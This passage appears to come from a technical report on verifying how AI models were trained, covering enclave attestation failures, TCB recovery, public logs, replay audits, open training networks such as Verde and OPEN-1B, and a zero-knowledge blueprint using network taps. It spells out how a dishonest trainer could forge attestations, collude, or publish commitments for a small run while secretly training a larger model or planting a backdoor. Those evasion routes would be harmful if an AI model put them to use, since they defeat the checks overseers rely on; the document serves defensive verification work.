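A prover can make attempts in private until one works. A well-funded attacker could make 2⁶⁴ attempts, but about 2¹²⁸ is far beyond any computer.

*On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) disproved the strongest versions of the conjecture. The 128-bit figure in the example therefore no longer has even a plausible conjecture supporting it, and the true security could be anywhere between the two figures. This result doesn't give anyone a way to forge a proof. The Ethereum Foundation (2025) responded by calling for 128-bit security that developers can prove without conjectures. In August 2026, it reported that nearly all hash-based proofs in practical use still relied on results about proximity gaps, and that their full security target held only if the remaining conjectures were true (Ethereum Foundation, 2026).

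Projects that post proofs on a blockchain usually convert them to Groth16 at the end. This adds a trusted setup, in which participants use secret random numbers to make the system's keys and then destroy the numbers. Anyone who recovered the full secret could forge proofs. A typical setup has many participants, and just one of them destroying their share prevents forgery.

Groth16 also depends on elliptic curves, which many digital signatures use too. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards institute. They didn't name any algorithm, so the announcement is not evidence that Groth16 or Intel's signatures are broken. *NSA Post-Quantum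 Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a broader warning from Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, to assume that the problem concerns anything using elliptic curves or RSA, another common method.

A day after the joint statement, the Ethereum Foundation warned that today's computers could attack a cryptographic system used by privacy apps such as Tornado Cash (Abrams, 2026, *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*). Tornado Cash uses Groth16 among other components, so a verifier should find out whether the warning applies to Groth16 before relying on it for a training attestation.

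A verifier who doesn't need a blockchain could skip the conversion and check the larger hash-based proof. But the processors sign their quotes with elliptic-curve keys too, and only Intel can change that signature scheme.

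## What old attestations are worth after an enclave is broken

In October 2025, TEE.fail showed that someone with physical access to a server could forge quotes that passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. A training run can last months and people may use the model for years, so a verifier needs to know how such a discovery affects the quotes it already holds.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) restates the company's position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Both companies leave it to the data centre's operator to keep attackers away from the machines. That makes sense for a bank renting servers from a large cloud company, but not for a trainer that owns its servers, because the party responsible for keeping attackers out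 is also the one that might carry out the attack.

*Poster* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) reports that Intel has indicated that no microcode update can fix current processors, and *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for new hardware. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues) announced another physical attack that forges Intel TDX attestations. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes forging AMD attestation reports with software alone on an older generation of server chips, and *Mior* (2026) describes a different software attack that also forges them.

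The main response has been to check who controls a machine as well as what it runs. Chuang and colleagues report that many enclave users, including some open networks, have moved toward doing this.

### How TCB recovery changes a verdict

Vendors deal with patchable flaws through TCB recovery. The trusted computing base, or TCB, is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for an enclave to be secure. Its updatable components have security version numbers, which the vendor can raise when an update fixes a security problem. Scott_R_Intel, in *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, defines a TCB level as the list of a platform's components and their numbers. The verifier looks up a quote's numbers in Intel's signed table to find the platform's status:

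- **UpToDate:** the platform has every fix that the table requires.
- **ConfigurationNeeded or SWHardeningNeeded:** the platform has the fixes, but its settings or the enclave's own software may still need to guard against a known problem.
- **OutOfDate:** the platform lacks a required fix.
- **Revoked:** nobody should trust a platform at this level.

Suppose a server's microcode has number 7 and its TDX software has number 4. On Monday, Intel's table lists this combination as "UpToDate". On Tuesday, Intel releases a fix that raises the TDX number to 5, and its new table lists the old combination as "OutOfDate". Unless the operator installs the fix, the server's next quote will get the status "OutOfDate". Every quote the server made before Tuesday will also get that status if the verifier checks it against the new table, because those quotes contain the same numbers.

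The verdict therefore depends on which table the verifier uses. Intel gives each recovery an evaluation data number, and the latest recovery has the highest number. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* lists two dates for recovery 21, which covers TDX. Verifiers who ask for "early" tables have had the new requirements since 10 February 2026, but those who use the default "standard" tables will not get them until 10 February 2027.

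Beekman (2025) explains in *Act now* how this gap grew. Old and new tables used to be valid together for at most six weeks. The overlap rose to six months for the March 2024 recovery and 12 months for the November 2024 recovery. Until Intel began publishing the list of evaluation numbers in 2025, a verifier relying only on Intel's root certificate could not detect that it had received an older table.

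Intel allows grace periods because an immediate change to "OutOfDate" could cut off a large share of users whose machines still need the update. A service provider can create its own grace period by saving the old tables just before the new ones appear, but it lasts only until the saved tables expire. Intel advises verifiers who want more control to check the status, then whether the date attached to the platform's patch level is recent enough, and then which security advisories apply.

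Intel can revoke an individual machine's certificate by adding it to a revocation list. Quotes that depend on that certificate then fail, whatever the machine's patch level. After TEE.fail, Intel updated its lists to block fake quotes from a bot that the researchers had built. Verifiers needed a list fetched after 9 November, 12 days after the announcement, and would still accept the bot's quotes if they used an older saved list.

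### When a patch helps

A patch works well against a firmware flaw. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists fixes from December 2025 and the minimum version numbers a verifier can require. A machine that reports a high enough version has the fix, as long as an attacker can't forge the report.

AMD tries to ensure this by giving each machine a new signing key when its firmware version changes. Simplified to one component, the secret behind the key for version v − 1 is a hash of the secret for version v:

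Kᵥ₋₁ = H(Kᵥ)

A thief who takes K₅ can calculate K₄ and K₃ but not K₆. After the update to version 6, the thief can't forge a report from the patched firmware, but can still forge reports from version 5 or earlier.

Shen and Qin extracted the root secret from which the processor derives all these keys. With it, an attacker can forge reports for any firmware version, including versions AMD has not released yet. AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depends on a vulnerability it had already disclosed. But a verifier can no longer use the reported version to tell whether one of these chips has the fix.

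When a key leaks, the vendor has to revoke the key's certificate as well as fix the cause. But Intel can revoke only the keys it knows about. It knew about the TEE.fail key because the researchers reported it, which a thief wouldn't do. Sakurai points out that the vendor may take time to process even a reported compromise, and proposes that the machine's owner issue and revoke its own certificates. Checking one of these certificates adds about 5 milliseconds to verification.

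Patches and revocation don't remove a physical weakness. The operator can replace a stolen key, but someone who still has access to the machine can steal the new one. AMD does sometimes fix physical attacks that it considers out of scope. For example, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025. Where no fix exists, the verifier has to rely on whoever controls access to the building.

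### Signing for the past

A quote contains no trustworthy date. The verifier's random number shows only that the quote is fresh when it arrives, so someone who checks it two years later must trust the trainer about its age. Someone who steals a key today can sign a quote with an old patch level, put an old public random number in its message field, and present it as evidence from last year.

Software companies have a similar problem with signed programs, and they solve it with timestamps. When a developer signs a program, an independent service signs a hash of the signature together with the current time. Suppose a thief steals the developer's key on 10 May and the developer finds out on 1 June. The issuer of the developer's certificate can revoke the certificate as of 10 May. Computers then still accept a program timestamped 3 May but reject one timestamped 20 May.

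A trainer can get much the same protection by putting a hash of each quote in a public log that others run and nobody can rewrite. An entry from 3 May proves that the quote existed by that date, and a thief who gets the key in June can't add entries to May's log. The log would also help if someone broke the signature scheme itself, as long as the log's hashes remained secure and others had kept copies.

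But the entry doesn't prove that the enclave was sound on 3 May. A trainer who had already stolen the key, or who knew about a flaw before the public did, could log forged quotes every week, and the entries would look the same as genuine ones.

The code-signing comparison also fails when we need to know the date of the theft. A software developer is usually the victim and wants to find out when the thief got in, but in training attestation the trainer may be the thief and may want to hide the date. The date a flaw becomes public shows only when other people learned about it. In March 2026, a researcher reported extracting a key from an older Intel platform. Intel (2026) replied that the work seemed to use an unpatched machine and weaknesses it had already addressed, some dating back to 2017. Someone else could have exploited those weaknesses years before the researcher's report.

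The trainer should also log the tables and revocation lists that applied at the time. Without them, a later verifier can't easily tell whether the platform was "UpToDate" when it produced the quote.

### A 90-day run with a flaw on day 60

Suppose a trainer runs a job for 90 days on one attested server. It logs 13 quotes, one every seven days and a final one on day 90. Each quote contains the latest link in the transcript's hash chain and covers the steps since the previous quote. On day 60, researchers disclose a flaw.

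A strict verifier accepts a quote only if, given everything known now, the trainer could not have forged it or tampered with the enclave. A lenient verifier accepts any quote that passed the vendor's checks when the trainer logged it.

| What researchers disclose on day 60 | Quotes that pass the strict rule | Quotes that pass the lenient rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A patchable flaw | 4 | 13 |
| A leaked signing key | 4 | 12 |
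| A physical weakness present from the start | 0 | 13 |

**Patchable flaw.** The trainer installs the fix on day 63, just after logging that day's quote. The nine quotes through day 63 came from a vulnerable platform, so the strict verifier keeps only those from days 70, 77, 84 and 90. The lenient verifier keeps all 13 if it uses Intel's standard tables, because those tables would not require the fix for another year. With the early tables, it would reject the quote from day 63.

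**Leaked key.** The vendor revokes the certificate on day 60, and the trainer switches to a new key after the day-63 quote. The strict verifier rejects all nine quotes signed with the old key. It accepts the last four only if the trainer has also fixed whatever caused the leak. The lenient verifier treats day 60 as the date of the theft, so it rejects only the quote from day 63. If an investigation shows the theft happened on day 40, the lenient verifier should also reject the quotes from days 42, 49 and 56, which leaves nine accepted quotes.

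If the weakness is physical, the strict verifier rejects every quote, including those made after the disclosure, while the lenient verifier may not notice a problem. Intel's lists of TCB recoveries up to February 2026 include no fix for TEE.fail, and Chuang and colleagues took their keys from machines with "UpToDate" status. A verifier who follows Intel's tables automatically would therefore accept all 13 quotes.

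In all three cases, both verifiers reject a quote for day 30 that first appears on day 65, because the log has no entry for it. Without the log, a lenient verifier could not tell this quote from an honest one.

The strict rule is better for a high-stakes claim, but it can leave very little usable evidence. Four good quotes out of 13 show only that the last 27 days of training followed the declared procedure, starting from the weights that existed on day 63. If those weights contained a backdoor, the final model may contain it too.

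The lenient rule is reasonable for a patchable flaw when the trainer had no obvious way to know about it early, but it is hard to defend for a physical weakness in a server the trainer owns. The vendors had already excluded physical attacks before TEE.fail, and Intel's announcement mentions two earlier attacks of the same type on older servers.

### Replaying a run after its quotes fail

Breaking an enclave doesn't change the hashes already in the public log. If the trainer kept the training data, checkpoints, optimizer states, random seeds and software, an auditor can replay the part of the run whose quotes can no longer be trusted and compare the results with those hashes.

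The surviving quotes reduce how much of the 90-day run the verifier has to replay. After a key leak, a verifier following the lenient rule replays only days 56 to 63, about 8% of the original computation. One following the strict rule replays days 0 to 63, or 70%. After a physical weakness, the strict verifier would have to replay the whole run.

If the auditor replays every doubtful step and the results match exactly, the verifier no longer needs the failed quotes to know how the trainer made the model. It doesn't matter when the trainer wrote the records, because the replay shows that the declared data and starting weights lead to the right result. If the auditor replays only a sample, the verifier still needs the log to confirm that the trainer committed to the records before the auditor drew the sample.

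If the trainer won't show an auditor the weights and data, a newer enclave could do the replay, or the trainer could produce succinct proofs from the same records. At the thousandfold ratio given earlier, proving the seven-day gap would take the original cluster about 19 years, so proofs are practical only for a small sample.

Replay can't undo a leak of data from the broken enclave or rule out undeclared work on the same hardware.

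### The price of keeping the records

Take a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. A full checkpoint with 32-bit weights and two running averages needs 12 bytes per parameter, or 840 GB. Storing the data at 4 bytes per token takes 60 TB. The table assumes storage at $20 per terabyte per month:

| Checkpoints kept | Checkpoints and data | Storage cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
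| One a day | 136 TB | about $33,000 |
| One an hour | 1,875 TB | about $450,000 |

These records are much smaller for the length of the run than AFTUNE's, because they leave out the activations and an auditor recomputes them.

Training this model would take roughly 4.4 million NVIDIA H100 GPU-hours at 40% of peak speed, or about $9 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Keeping daily checkpoints for a year costs less than 0.4% of that, a small expense for a trainer whose customers or regulators might one day reject its quotes. Replaying the training would cost much more, about $700,000 for the seven-day gap and about $6 million for the first 63 days.

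Hourly checkpoints cost more to keep but make sampling more likely to catch tampering. Suppose a trainer tampered with ten hours of training in a single day, and the auditor can afford to replay a tenth of the first 63 days. With hourly checkpoints, the auditor can replay 151 separate hours chosen at random and has about a 65% chance of catching the trainer. With daily checkpoints, the same budget covers only six whole days, and the chance that they include the day of the tampering is about 10%.

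If the trainer tampered with only one hour of training, which is long enough to plant a backdoor, both methods catch it about 10% of the time. Only a full replay of the doubtful period can rule out such a brief attack.

The records also become harder to use as they age. After ten years, the original software and type of GPU may be difficult to find. If the trainer has had to delete some of the data, for example because a licence expired or someone exercised a privacy right, an auditor can't replay the steps that used it.

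### How long an attestation stays valid

No published standard or law appears to set how long a training attestation stays valid, or what should happen to it when someone breaks the enclave. Vendors do have rules for the underlying evidence, and these can invalidate an old quote even if nobody has found a flaw. Intel stops assessing a processor for vulnerabilities at the end of its servicing life, and from the next TCB recovery, Intel's tables no longer give that processor any positive status. A quote from an honest run years earlier would then fail a check against the current table.

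The closest thing to an expiry rule is in a July 2026 Intel draft, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026). It describes a signed statement that a particular platform belongs to a named owner. Each statement must have a start and an end date. The draft sets no maximum period, and Intel's software defaults to five years. Bronk and colleagues recommend short periods and suggest renewing the statement at each TCB recovery.

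Such a statement can help an old quote remain credible despite a physical attack, but only if the verifier trusts the owner to have kept attackers out. A cloud company's statement about its own data centre could be useful evidence about a customer's training run, but a trainer's statement about its own servers adds nothing if the trainer is the suspect.

Under the draft, the verifier judges the statement as of a time it supplies, so it could check a quote from 2026 against the ownership records from that year. It would need the log to confirm that the quote dates from 2026. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* adds that a factory reset gives an Intel platform a new identity, which makes old ownership statements useless to someone with a stolen key. After a reset, the owner's current statement also won't match honest quotes from before it, so the trainer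 has to keep the old statement with the old quotes.

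## How open training networks check their contributors

Open training networks pay strangers to work on AI models over the internet, using GPUs that the strangers control, so the verifier has reason to doubt the owner of nearly every server. A contributor can save money by skipping work, or may want to plant a backdoor, and has unlimited physical access to the machine. Enclaves offer poor protection against someone with that access. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts the equipment for an attack like TEE.fail at about $1,000 and the time at about 15 minutes. Most of the designs below therefore recheck the work instead of relying on the hardware.

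### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

The most fully described method comes from Gensyn, a company that develops tools for decentralised AI. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts refereed delegation, which Canetti, Riva and Rothblum published for ordinary programs in 2013. The client gives the same job to two or more trainers and accepts the result if they all agree. If they disagree, a referee works out who is wrong. The referee needs far less computing power than the trainers, so the client can act as referee.

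Suppose two trainers disagree about a run of 8,000 steps, and each has saved 20 evenly spaced checkpoints:

1. Both send the referee hashes of their checkpoints. The hashes match at step 2,400 and differ at step 2,800.
2. Both rerun those 400 steps and save a checkpoint every 20. The hashes now match at step 2,640 and differ at step 2,660.
3. Both rerun those 20 steps and hash the result of each one. They first differ at step 2,653.
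4. Both run step 2,653 again and hash the inputs and outputs of every operation in it, such as each matrix product and weight update.
5. The referee finds the first operation where the hashes differ and decides who got it wrong.

Each trainer reruns 421 steps, about 5% of the job. Saving 100 checkpoints instead of 20 would cut this to about 1%, but for a model with 8 billion parameters, the checkpoints would need a few terabytes of storage instead of a few hundred gigabytes, even without the optimizer state. Hashing every step from the start would avoid most of the reruns but take too long. Arun and colleagues needed about 15 seconds to hash a model of this size and its optimizer state on an ordinary processor, which comes to 33 hours over 8,000 steps.

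How the referee decides depends on what the trainers disagree about. If they name different operations, the referee checks the model the client specified. If they give different inputs, the referee traces the input back to the starting checkpoint or to an earlier operation on which they agreed. Only if the inputs match and the outputs differ does the referee have to compute anything, and then it computes a single operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

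The hash a trainer gives for a step is the root of a Merkle tree containing all the operations in that step, so the trainer can't change its account of them halfway through.

### Why one honest trainer is enough

An honest trainer can't lose a dispute. Both sides agree on everything before the disputed operation, and the honest trainer did that operation correctly, so its result will match the referee's. With more than two trainers, the referee can settle the disputes in pairs, and the honest one will win each time, even if most of the trainers are dishonest and a majority vote would fail.

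The guarantee disappears if all of them are dishonest. Two trainers who return the same false result never trigger a dispute, and in an open network one person can register many accounts. Say an attacker controls 5% of the accounts and the client picks two at random for each task. The attacker gets both with probability 0.25%. But if the client splits a run into 1,000 tasks, the chance that the attacker fully controls at least one of them is

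1 − (1 − 0.05²)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 92%

One task may be enough to plant a backdoor. Assigning three trainers to each task lowers the chance to about 12% but raises the cost of the run by 50%. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that Verde needs a pool of trainers who are unlikely to collude or to fail together, as they might if they rented from the same data centre.

A lazy trainer could also copy the other's result. To prevent this, each trainer should first submit a hash of its result combined with a secret random number, and reveal both only after everyone has submitted.

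### The cost of identical results

Verde works only if honest trainers produce bitwise identical results. Otherwise, two honest trainers with different GPUs could disagree because of rounding, and the referee would wrongly find one of them at fault. Gensyn's RepOps library prevents this by fixing the order of additions. The GPU can still compute many entries of a matrix product at once, but it adds the terms within each entry one after another.

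This makes less use of the GPU's parallel hardware. Arun and colleagues compared RepOps with the usual optimised software:

| Model | GPU | Added time, running the model | Added time, training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion | T4, 16 GB | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (LoRA only) |

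Two trainers with A100s would together use about 3.3 times as much computing time on the 1-billion-parameter Llama as one ordinary run, or 9.5 times as much with the older T4s. By comparison, Arun and colleagues estimate that a succinct proof takes at least 10,000 times the original computation.

The 2025 version of RepOps worked only with 32-bit numbers on a single GPU. Donaghy and colleagues removed both limits for OPEN-1B by also fixing the order in which GPUs combine their gradients. They trained the 1.61-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens, using 48 H100 GPUs for about 28 days. They had to restart the run from earlier checkpoints several times because of engineering problems, and they checked each restart by comparing hashes on the repeated steps.

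OPEN-1B uses public auditors in place of duplicate trainers. Each auditor replays a few steps, and together they are supposed to cover the run. A typical step took 28 seconds on the cluster, so replaying it on one H100 at the same per-GPU rate would take about 22 minutes, and replaying all 80,957 steps would take nearly four years. The auditors also need to coordinate, because if they picked steps at random, 80,957 single-step audits would leave about 37% of the steps unchecked.

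### What Gensyn has running

Gensyn's live network does not currently appear to offer training on strangers' machines. Binance's *Gensyn's Vision* dates the launch of the main network to 22 April 2026, with a prediction market called Delphi as its first application. An earlier test network processed more than 230,000 training jobs. But as of November 2026, Gensyn's documentation lists RL Swarm, its tool for training across many people's machines, among its archived products and notes that no official swarms are running.

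It is less clear whether Verde is in use. In December 2025, Gensyn's *Introducing Delphi* listed evaluation with Verde as "coming soon". *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026) reports that Verde has been on the main network since April, and Gensyn's blog lists a post titled "Verde Verification System In Production". Even if Verde settles disputes there, the current documentation covers running finished models and trading on their predictions, not training new ones.

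The tool available today is the Reproducible Execution Environment (REE), which runs finished models with RepOps. It produces a receipt containing hashes of the model version, prompt, settings and answer. Gensyn's *Introducing REE* distinguishes validating a receipt from verifying it. Validating checks only that the hashes are consistent, so a carefully invented receipt would pass. Verifying means running the model again and comparing the answers.

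Version 0.6.0 of REE changed the exact bits that one common operation produces, so some earlier receipts no longer pass in newer versions. A verifier therefore has to keep the version that made the receipt. Parts of REE are proprietary, so a verifier who reruns a job relies on the same closed code as the person who ran it first, and a flaw in that code could affect both results.

On the training side, Gensyn has announced an 8-billion-parameter successor to OPEN-1B and describes it as still in training.

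### Checking samples instead of training steps

In some networks, strangers produce the training data and someone else updates the weights. This suits reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that score well. Generating the attempts takes a lot of computing, but contributors can do it with little communication. A cheating contributor might use a smaller model to save money, so the network has to check which model generated the attempts.

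Prime Intellect's method, described in *TOPLOC* (2025), does this with the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that the model computes internally as it processes text. It works like this:

1. The contributor finds the k largest values in the hidden state and notes their positions.
2. To save space, the contributor replaces each position with its remainder after division by a number that keeps them all distinct. Positions 5, 12 and 30 become 1, 0 and 2 after division by 4.
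3. The contributor stores the values as a polynomial that passes through these points, and submits it with the text.
4. The checker runs the declared model on the same text, finds the largest values and compares them with the polynomial.

The comparison allows for rounding. It counts how many values differ in their exponent, which sets a floating-point number's rough size. For the other values, it takes the mean and median differences in the remaining digits. All three figures must be below set limits. The checker can process all the words of a finished text in parallel, whereas the contributor had to generate them one by one.

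A contributor could still run the right model 100 times and submit only the answer it prefers. The hidden state would be genuine, so this comparison alone would not reveal the selection. The comparison also doesn't show what the party updating the weights did with the samples, so that party needs a separate check, such as replay.

Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes another open network for reinforcement learning, with its own verification pipeline and public training metrics.

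### Committees and scores

In OVIG, a system by Su and colleagues, the trainer commits on a blockchain to the weights, optimizer state and replay settings at the ends of each training interval. A committee then replays randomly chosen intervals and checks that the results match within a tolerance. The trainer gets paid only if every replayed interval passes.

The committee compares the full range of differences between the trainer's gradients and its own, because a single overall distance could hide a large change to a few weights. In the tests, saving evidence every 2,000 steps instead of every step cut storage about 2,000-fold on a Qwen3 language model, and the attacks still failed.

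The tolerance is more of a problem in an open network, where the trainer and the committee may have any kind of GPU. When Su and colleagues reused a limit with different GPUs, datasets or settings, it wrongly rejected 0.055% of honest intervals on average and 1.1% in the worst case. If the committee checks ten intervals and the errors are independent, about 0.5% of honest jobs would fail on average and about 10% in the worst case, and their trainers would lose their deposits.

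OVIG needs an honest majority on the committee, a stronger assumption than Verde's. If each member has an independent 10% chance of being dishonest, a committee of five has a dishonest majority 0.86% of the time. At the same rate, five Verde trainers would all be dishonest only 0.001% of the time. But each Verde trainer must run the whole job, while OVIG's committee replays only a sample.

Scoring each contribution by its effect on the model takes less computation. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* describes a system called Gauntlet, which estimates the model's loss before and after applying a contributor's update. Gauntlet also filters out contributors who are offline or out of sync, and is designed to keep them from all submitting the same work. It paid contributors real money to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters.

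0G's *Why verification matters for decentralized AI training* describes a much larger run on Bittensor, in which more than 70 contributors trained the 72-billion-parameter model Covenant-72B. Bittensor contributors who submit poor updates lose a deposit. Scoring updates works well against laziness, because skipped work doesn't improve the model, but it is weak against backdoors, which can leave ordinary performance almost unchanged, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments. 0G, a competitor of Bittensor, makes a similar criticism.

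Psyche, a network from Nous Research, has also trained a large model, with 40 billion parameters, in its Consilience run. According to Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche*, this was the largest distributed pretraining run up to that time. However, Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes a plan for Psyche to begin with a permissioned test network, which admits only approved participants, and to open up later. The Consilience run is good evidence that training over internet connections works at this size, but it doesn't show that the network could withstand cheating by strangers.

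### Enclaves in strangers' hands

0G relies mainly on enclaves. In its design, contributors bid for a job and train inside an enclave, which signs an attestation for every step. Other contributors check the attestation before applying the update, but no one repeats the computation. A blockchain keeps the history. 0G also suggests using deposits to choose contributors and allocate work.

The article argues that this removes the need to assume that contributors behave rationally. I find this unconvincing because the contributor owns the server, and someone who extracts its key can sign any update. The article also lists Intel SGX, AMD SEV and Arm TrustZone as suitable hardware. These protect work on the CPU, so training a large model at a practical speed would also require GPU enclaves and the joint attestation described earlier.

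The article reports no completed training run inside enclaves, although 0G presents the design as working. It mentions a 107-billion-parameter model, but as a demonstration of DiLoCoX, a method for reducing communication between machines.

None of these designs checks an enclave's work with replay or succinct proofs of training. Gensyn and OVIG use replay without enclaves, and 0G does the reverse. Optimistic TEE-Rollups combines the methods, but only for finished models. Having other contributors replay a small random share of 0G's attested steps would add an outside check on the enclaves.

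### Admitting only machines in known data centres

Other networks that use enclaves have responded to physical attacks by restricting who can join. WireTap is an attack on older Intel servers. In 2025, the researchers behind it used a forged quote to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain for private data, and received one of its central secrets. They advised such networks not to admit arbitrary machines. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that every network that published a response either already restricted who could join or began doing so. Its author works at Ritual, a company that also uses enclaves.

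An ordinary Intel quote doesn't show where a machine is. Google publishes the firmware for its protected virtual machines, so anyone with suitable hardware could run it at home and produce a quote that looks as if it came from Google's data centre. To rule this out, somebody has to vouch for the machine's location.

Some cloud companies vouch for their own machines. Microsoft's Azure signs evidence that a machine is running in its cloud, and Secret Network admits machines on Azure without manual approval. Other operators must be on an approved list or be approved by a network vote. Intel has proposed ownership statements that would let smaller hosting companies vouch for their machines too.

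Proof of Cloud is for cases where the data centre's operator can't or won't sign anything. Human witnesses check that a particular processor is under a known provider's control, and an alliance records the result. Secret Network, NEAR, Oasis and Nillion have announced a joint effort to support it. The plan has three levels:

- **Level 1:** human witnesses check the hardware.
- **Level 2:** cryptographic evidence links the enclave to a security module on the same machine.
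- **Level 3:** monitoring continues after the first check.

Only Level 1 was operating when the post appeared, and the public could not yet search the register. Checking processors one at a time doesn't scale to a large network. Without continuous monitoring, someone could move or tamper with a server after the witnesses had left.

These schemes make a physical attack by the contributor much harder, but the verifier then has to trust the data centre's operator and staff, and whoever keeps the list of approved sites. A government can also put secret legal pressure on an operator. In 2023, according to the post, US authorities issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient from telling the customer.

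The network also becomes much less open. Someone with a spare server at home can no longer join, and contributors who rent from the same few clouds are more likely to fail together. The post's author thinks entry could be partly open if many hosting companies can vouch for machines, but expects hardware that needs no vouching to take years.

Having more operators run the same job makes a false result easier to catch, because one honest operator is enough to reveal it. It also makes the data harder to keep secret if every operator holds it, since any of them could leak it.

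### What the verifier has to assume instead

Replaying the work means that the verifier no longer has to trust a chip maker's signing key. Each design needs other assumptions in its place:

| Design | Check | Main assumptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verde | Several trainers do the same job | At least one is honest, and the referee is fair |
| OPEN-1B | Outsiders replay individual steps | Honest auditors cover every step |
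| OVIG | A committee replays random intervals | Most members are honest, and the trainer fears losing its deposit |
| Prime Intellect's sample check | A checker recomputes hidden states | The checker is honest, and contributors don't select answers to suit themselves |
| Gauntlet | The network measures each update's effect | Harmful updates make the measured loss worse |
| 0G | An enclave signs each step | The chip maker is trustworthy, and contributors haven't broken their enclaves |

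Deposits matter most when the client checks only part of the work. A client could use Verde on a random 10% of tasks, which would reduce the duplicated computation from 100% to 10%. Under the deterrence condition given earlier, the penalty would then have to exceed nine times what a trainer gains by cheating, even if the second trainer is always honest. Arun and colleagues leave payments and penalties to future work. In a network where anyone can join, a trainer who gets caught can rejoin under another name, so they may lose only their deposit.

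Replay also requires the records to be available. A Verde trainer that has deleted its checkpoints can't defend its result. Su and colleagues assume that the trainer keeps the evidence and hands it over. Missing records have to count as a failed check, which also punishes an honest trainer whose disk fails.

The strangers who recheck the training need access to the data and the weights, so these designs suit a public project like OPEN-1B better than a company with private data.

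## Proving sampled training steps against an outside record of network traffic

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues published a blueprint for using zero-knowledge proofs to check the pretraining of the most advanced models. Unlike with replay, an auditor, perhaps working for a government, would not need to see the data, the weights or the architecture. The design is supported by estimates, and nobody has built it. Its main measurements are of the overhead of making GPU results repeatable on a model with 7 billion parameters.

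### Commitments to a run that never took place

Before training, the trainer publishes a commitment to a private specification of the training step, the dataset and the starting weights. During training, its GPUs hash six arrays in every layer at every step, including the layer's input and output, and the trainer adds the hashes to a public chain.

Because the trainer makes all these commitments itself, the commitments could describe a computation that the cluster never carried out. For example, a company that promised to train only a small model could train it on a few machines, publish consistent commitments from that run, and use the rest of the cluster to train a much larger model. Every sampled step of the small run would still pass verification.

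The blueprint's remedy is an independent record of the traffic between the training machines, which exchange activations or gradients at every step. If the training is repeatable bit for bit, the trainer can regenerate the same messages from the same inputs and show that they match the record. In the example, the larger model's messages would not match the small model's commitments.

### A tap or an attested network card

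In the stronger version, the auditor installs a tap, a passive device that copies the traffic on a cable and hashes it. The auditor no longer needs to trust a chip maker's signing key, but must keep the trainer from tampering with the tap or running cables that bypass it. Commercial taps exist, but an open, formally verified one that can hash 400 gigabits per second is still a research goal.

The trainer also has reason to worry about the tap, because readable activations and gradients pass through it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add a secret key to the hashes so that the auditor can't use them to confirm guesses about the traffic. The auditor owns the tap but must not know this key. The researchers don't solve the problem of collusion between the trainer and whoever controls the tap, although rivals could each build their own taps as a cross-check.

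The weaker version uses a programmable network card that hashes the traffic and attests its own firmware. Trainers could deploy it on existing clusters, but the auditor would have to trust a manufacturer's keys, firmware and supply chain, much as with an enclave. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues see it as a way to start while others develop the taps. Hashing speed is a problem here too, as they put NVIDIA's BlueField-3 card at about 10 GB per second, a fifth of what a 400-gigabit link can carry.

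### One challenge from start to finish

1. Before training, the auditor commits to a secret random seed.
2. After the run, the auditor signs the last link of the hash chain and reveals the seed, which determines the steps, layers and entries to check.
3. The trainer loads the saved weights for a chosen step and reruns the relevant part on its GPUs.
4. The trainer gives the requested values to a zkVM, along with the hashes that connect them to the commitments.
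5. The zkVM checks that the values belong to the committed arrays and that the arithmetic is correct. If a value went to another machine, it also checks that the value appears in the traffic record.
6. The auditor receives a proof of about 200 KB, which takes milliseconds to check.

Here is a small example. One machine multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix, replaces negative results with zero, and sends the rest to a second machine. The auditor picks an entry that comes from the input row (1, 2) and the weight column (3, −0.5). The zkVM computes

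1 × 3 + 2 × (−0.5) = 2

and checks that the committed result also has a 2 in that position. The recorded message must contain a 2 at the place given by the specification. If the machines had really been training a different model, the message would almost certainly contain something else.

### Proving the GPU's own arithmetic

GPUs usually multiply in BF16, a 16-bit format, and add the products in FP32, a 32-bit format. The blueprint gives the zkVM special circuits, called precompiles, for these operations. Each circuit splits a number into its sign, exponent and digits, treats these as whole numbers, and uses equations to enforce the format's rounding rules. One multiplication and addition takes about 90 equations, with estimates from 50 to 150. Many other functions need only a lookup table, because BF16 has just 65,536 possible values.

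A missing equation in one of these circuits could let a false result pass, as in the zkVM bugs described earlier. Each type of GPU also currently needs its own hand-built circuit because different types round differently. *Hawkeye* reproduced GPU results on an ordinary processor, which suggests that developers can work out the rules each circuit must follow.

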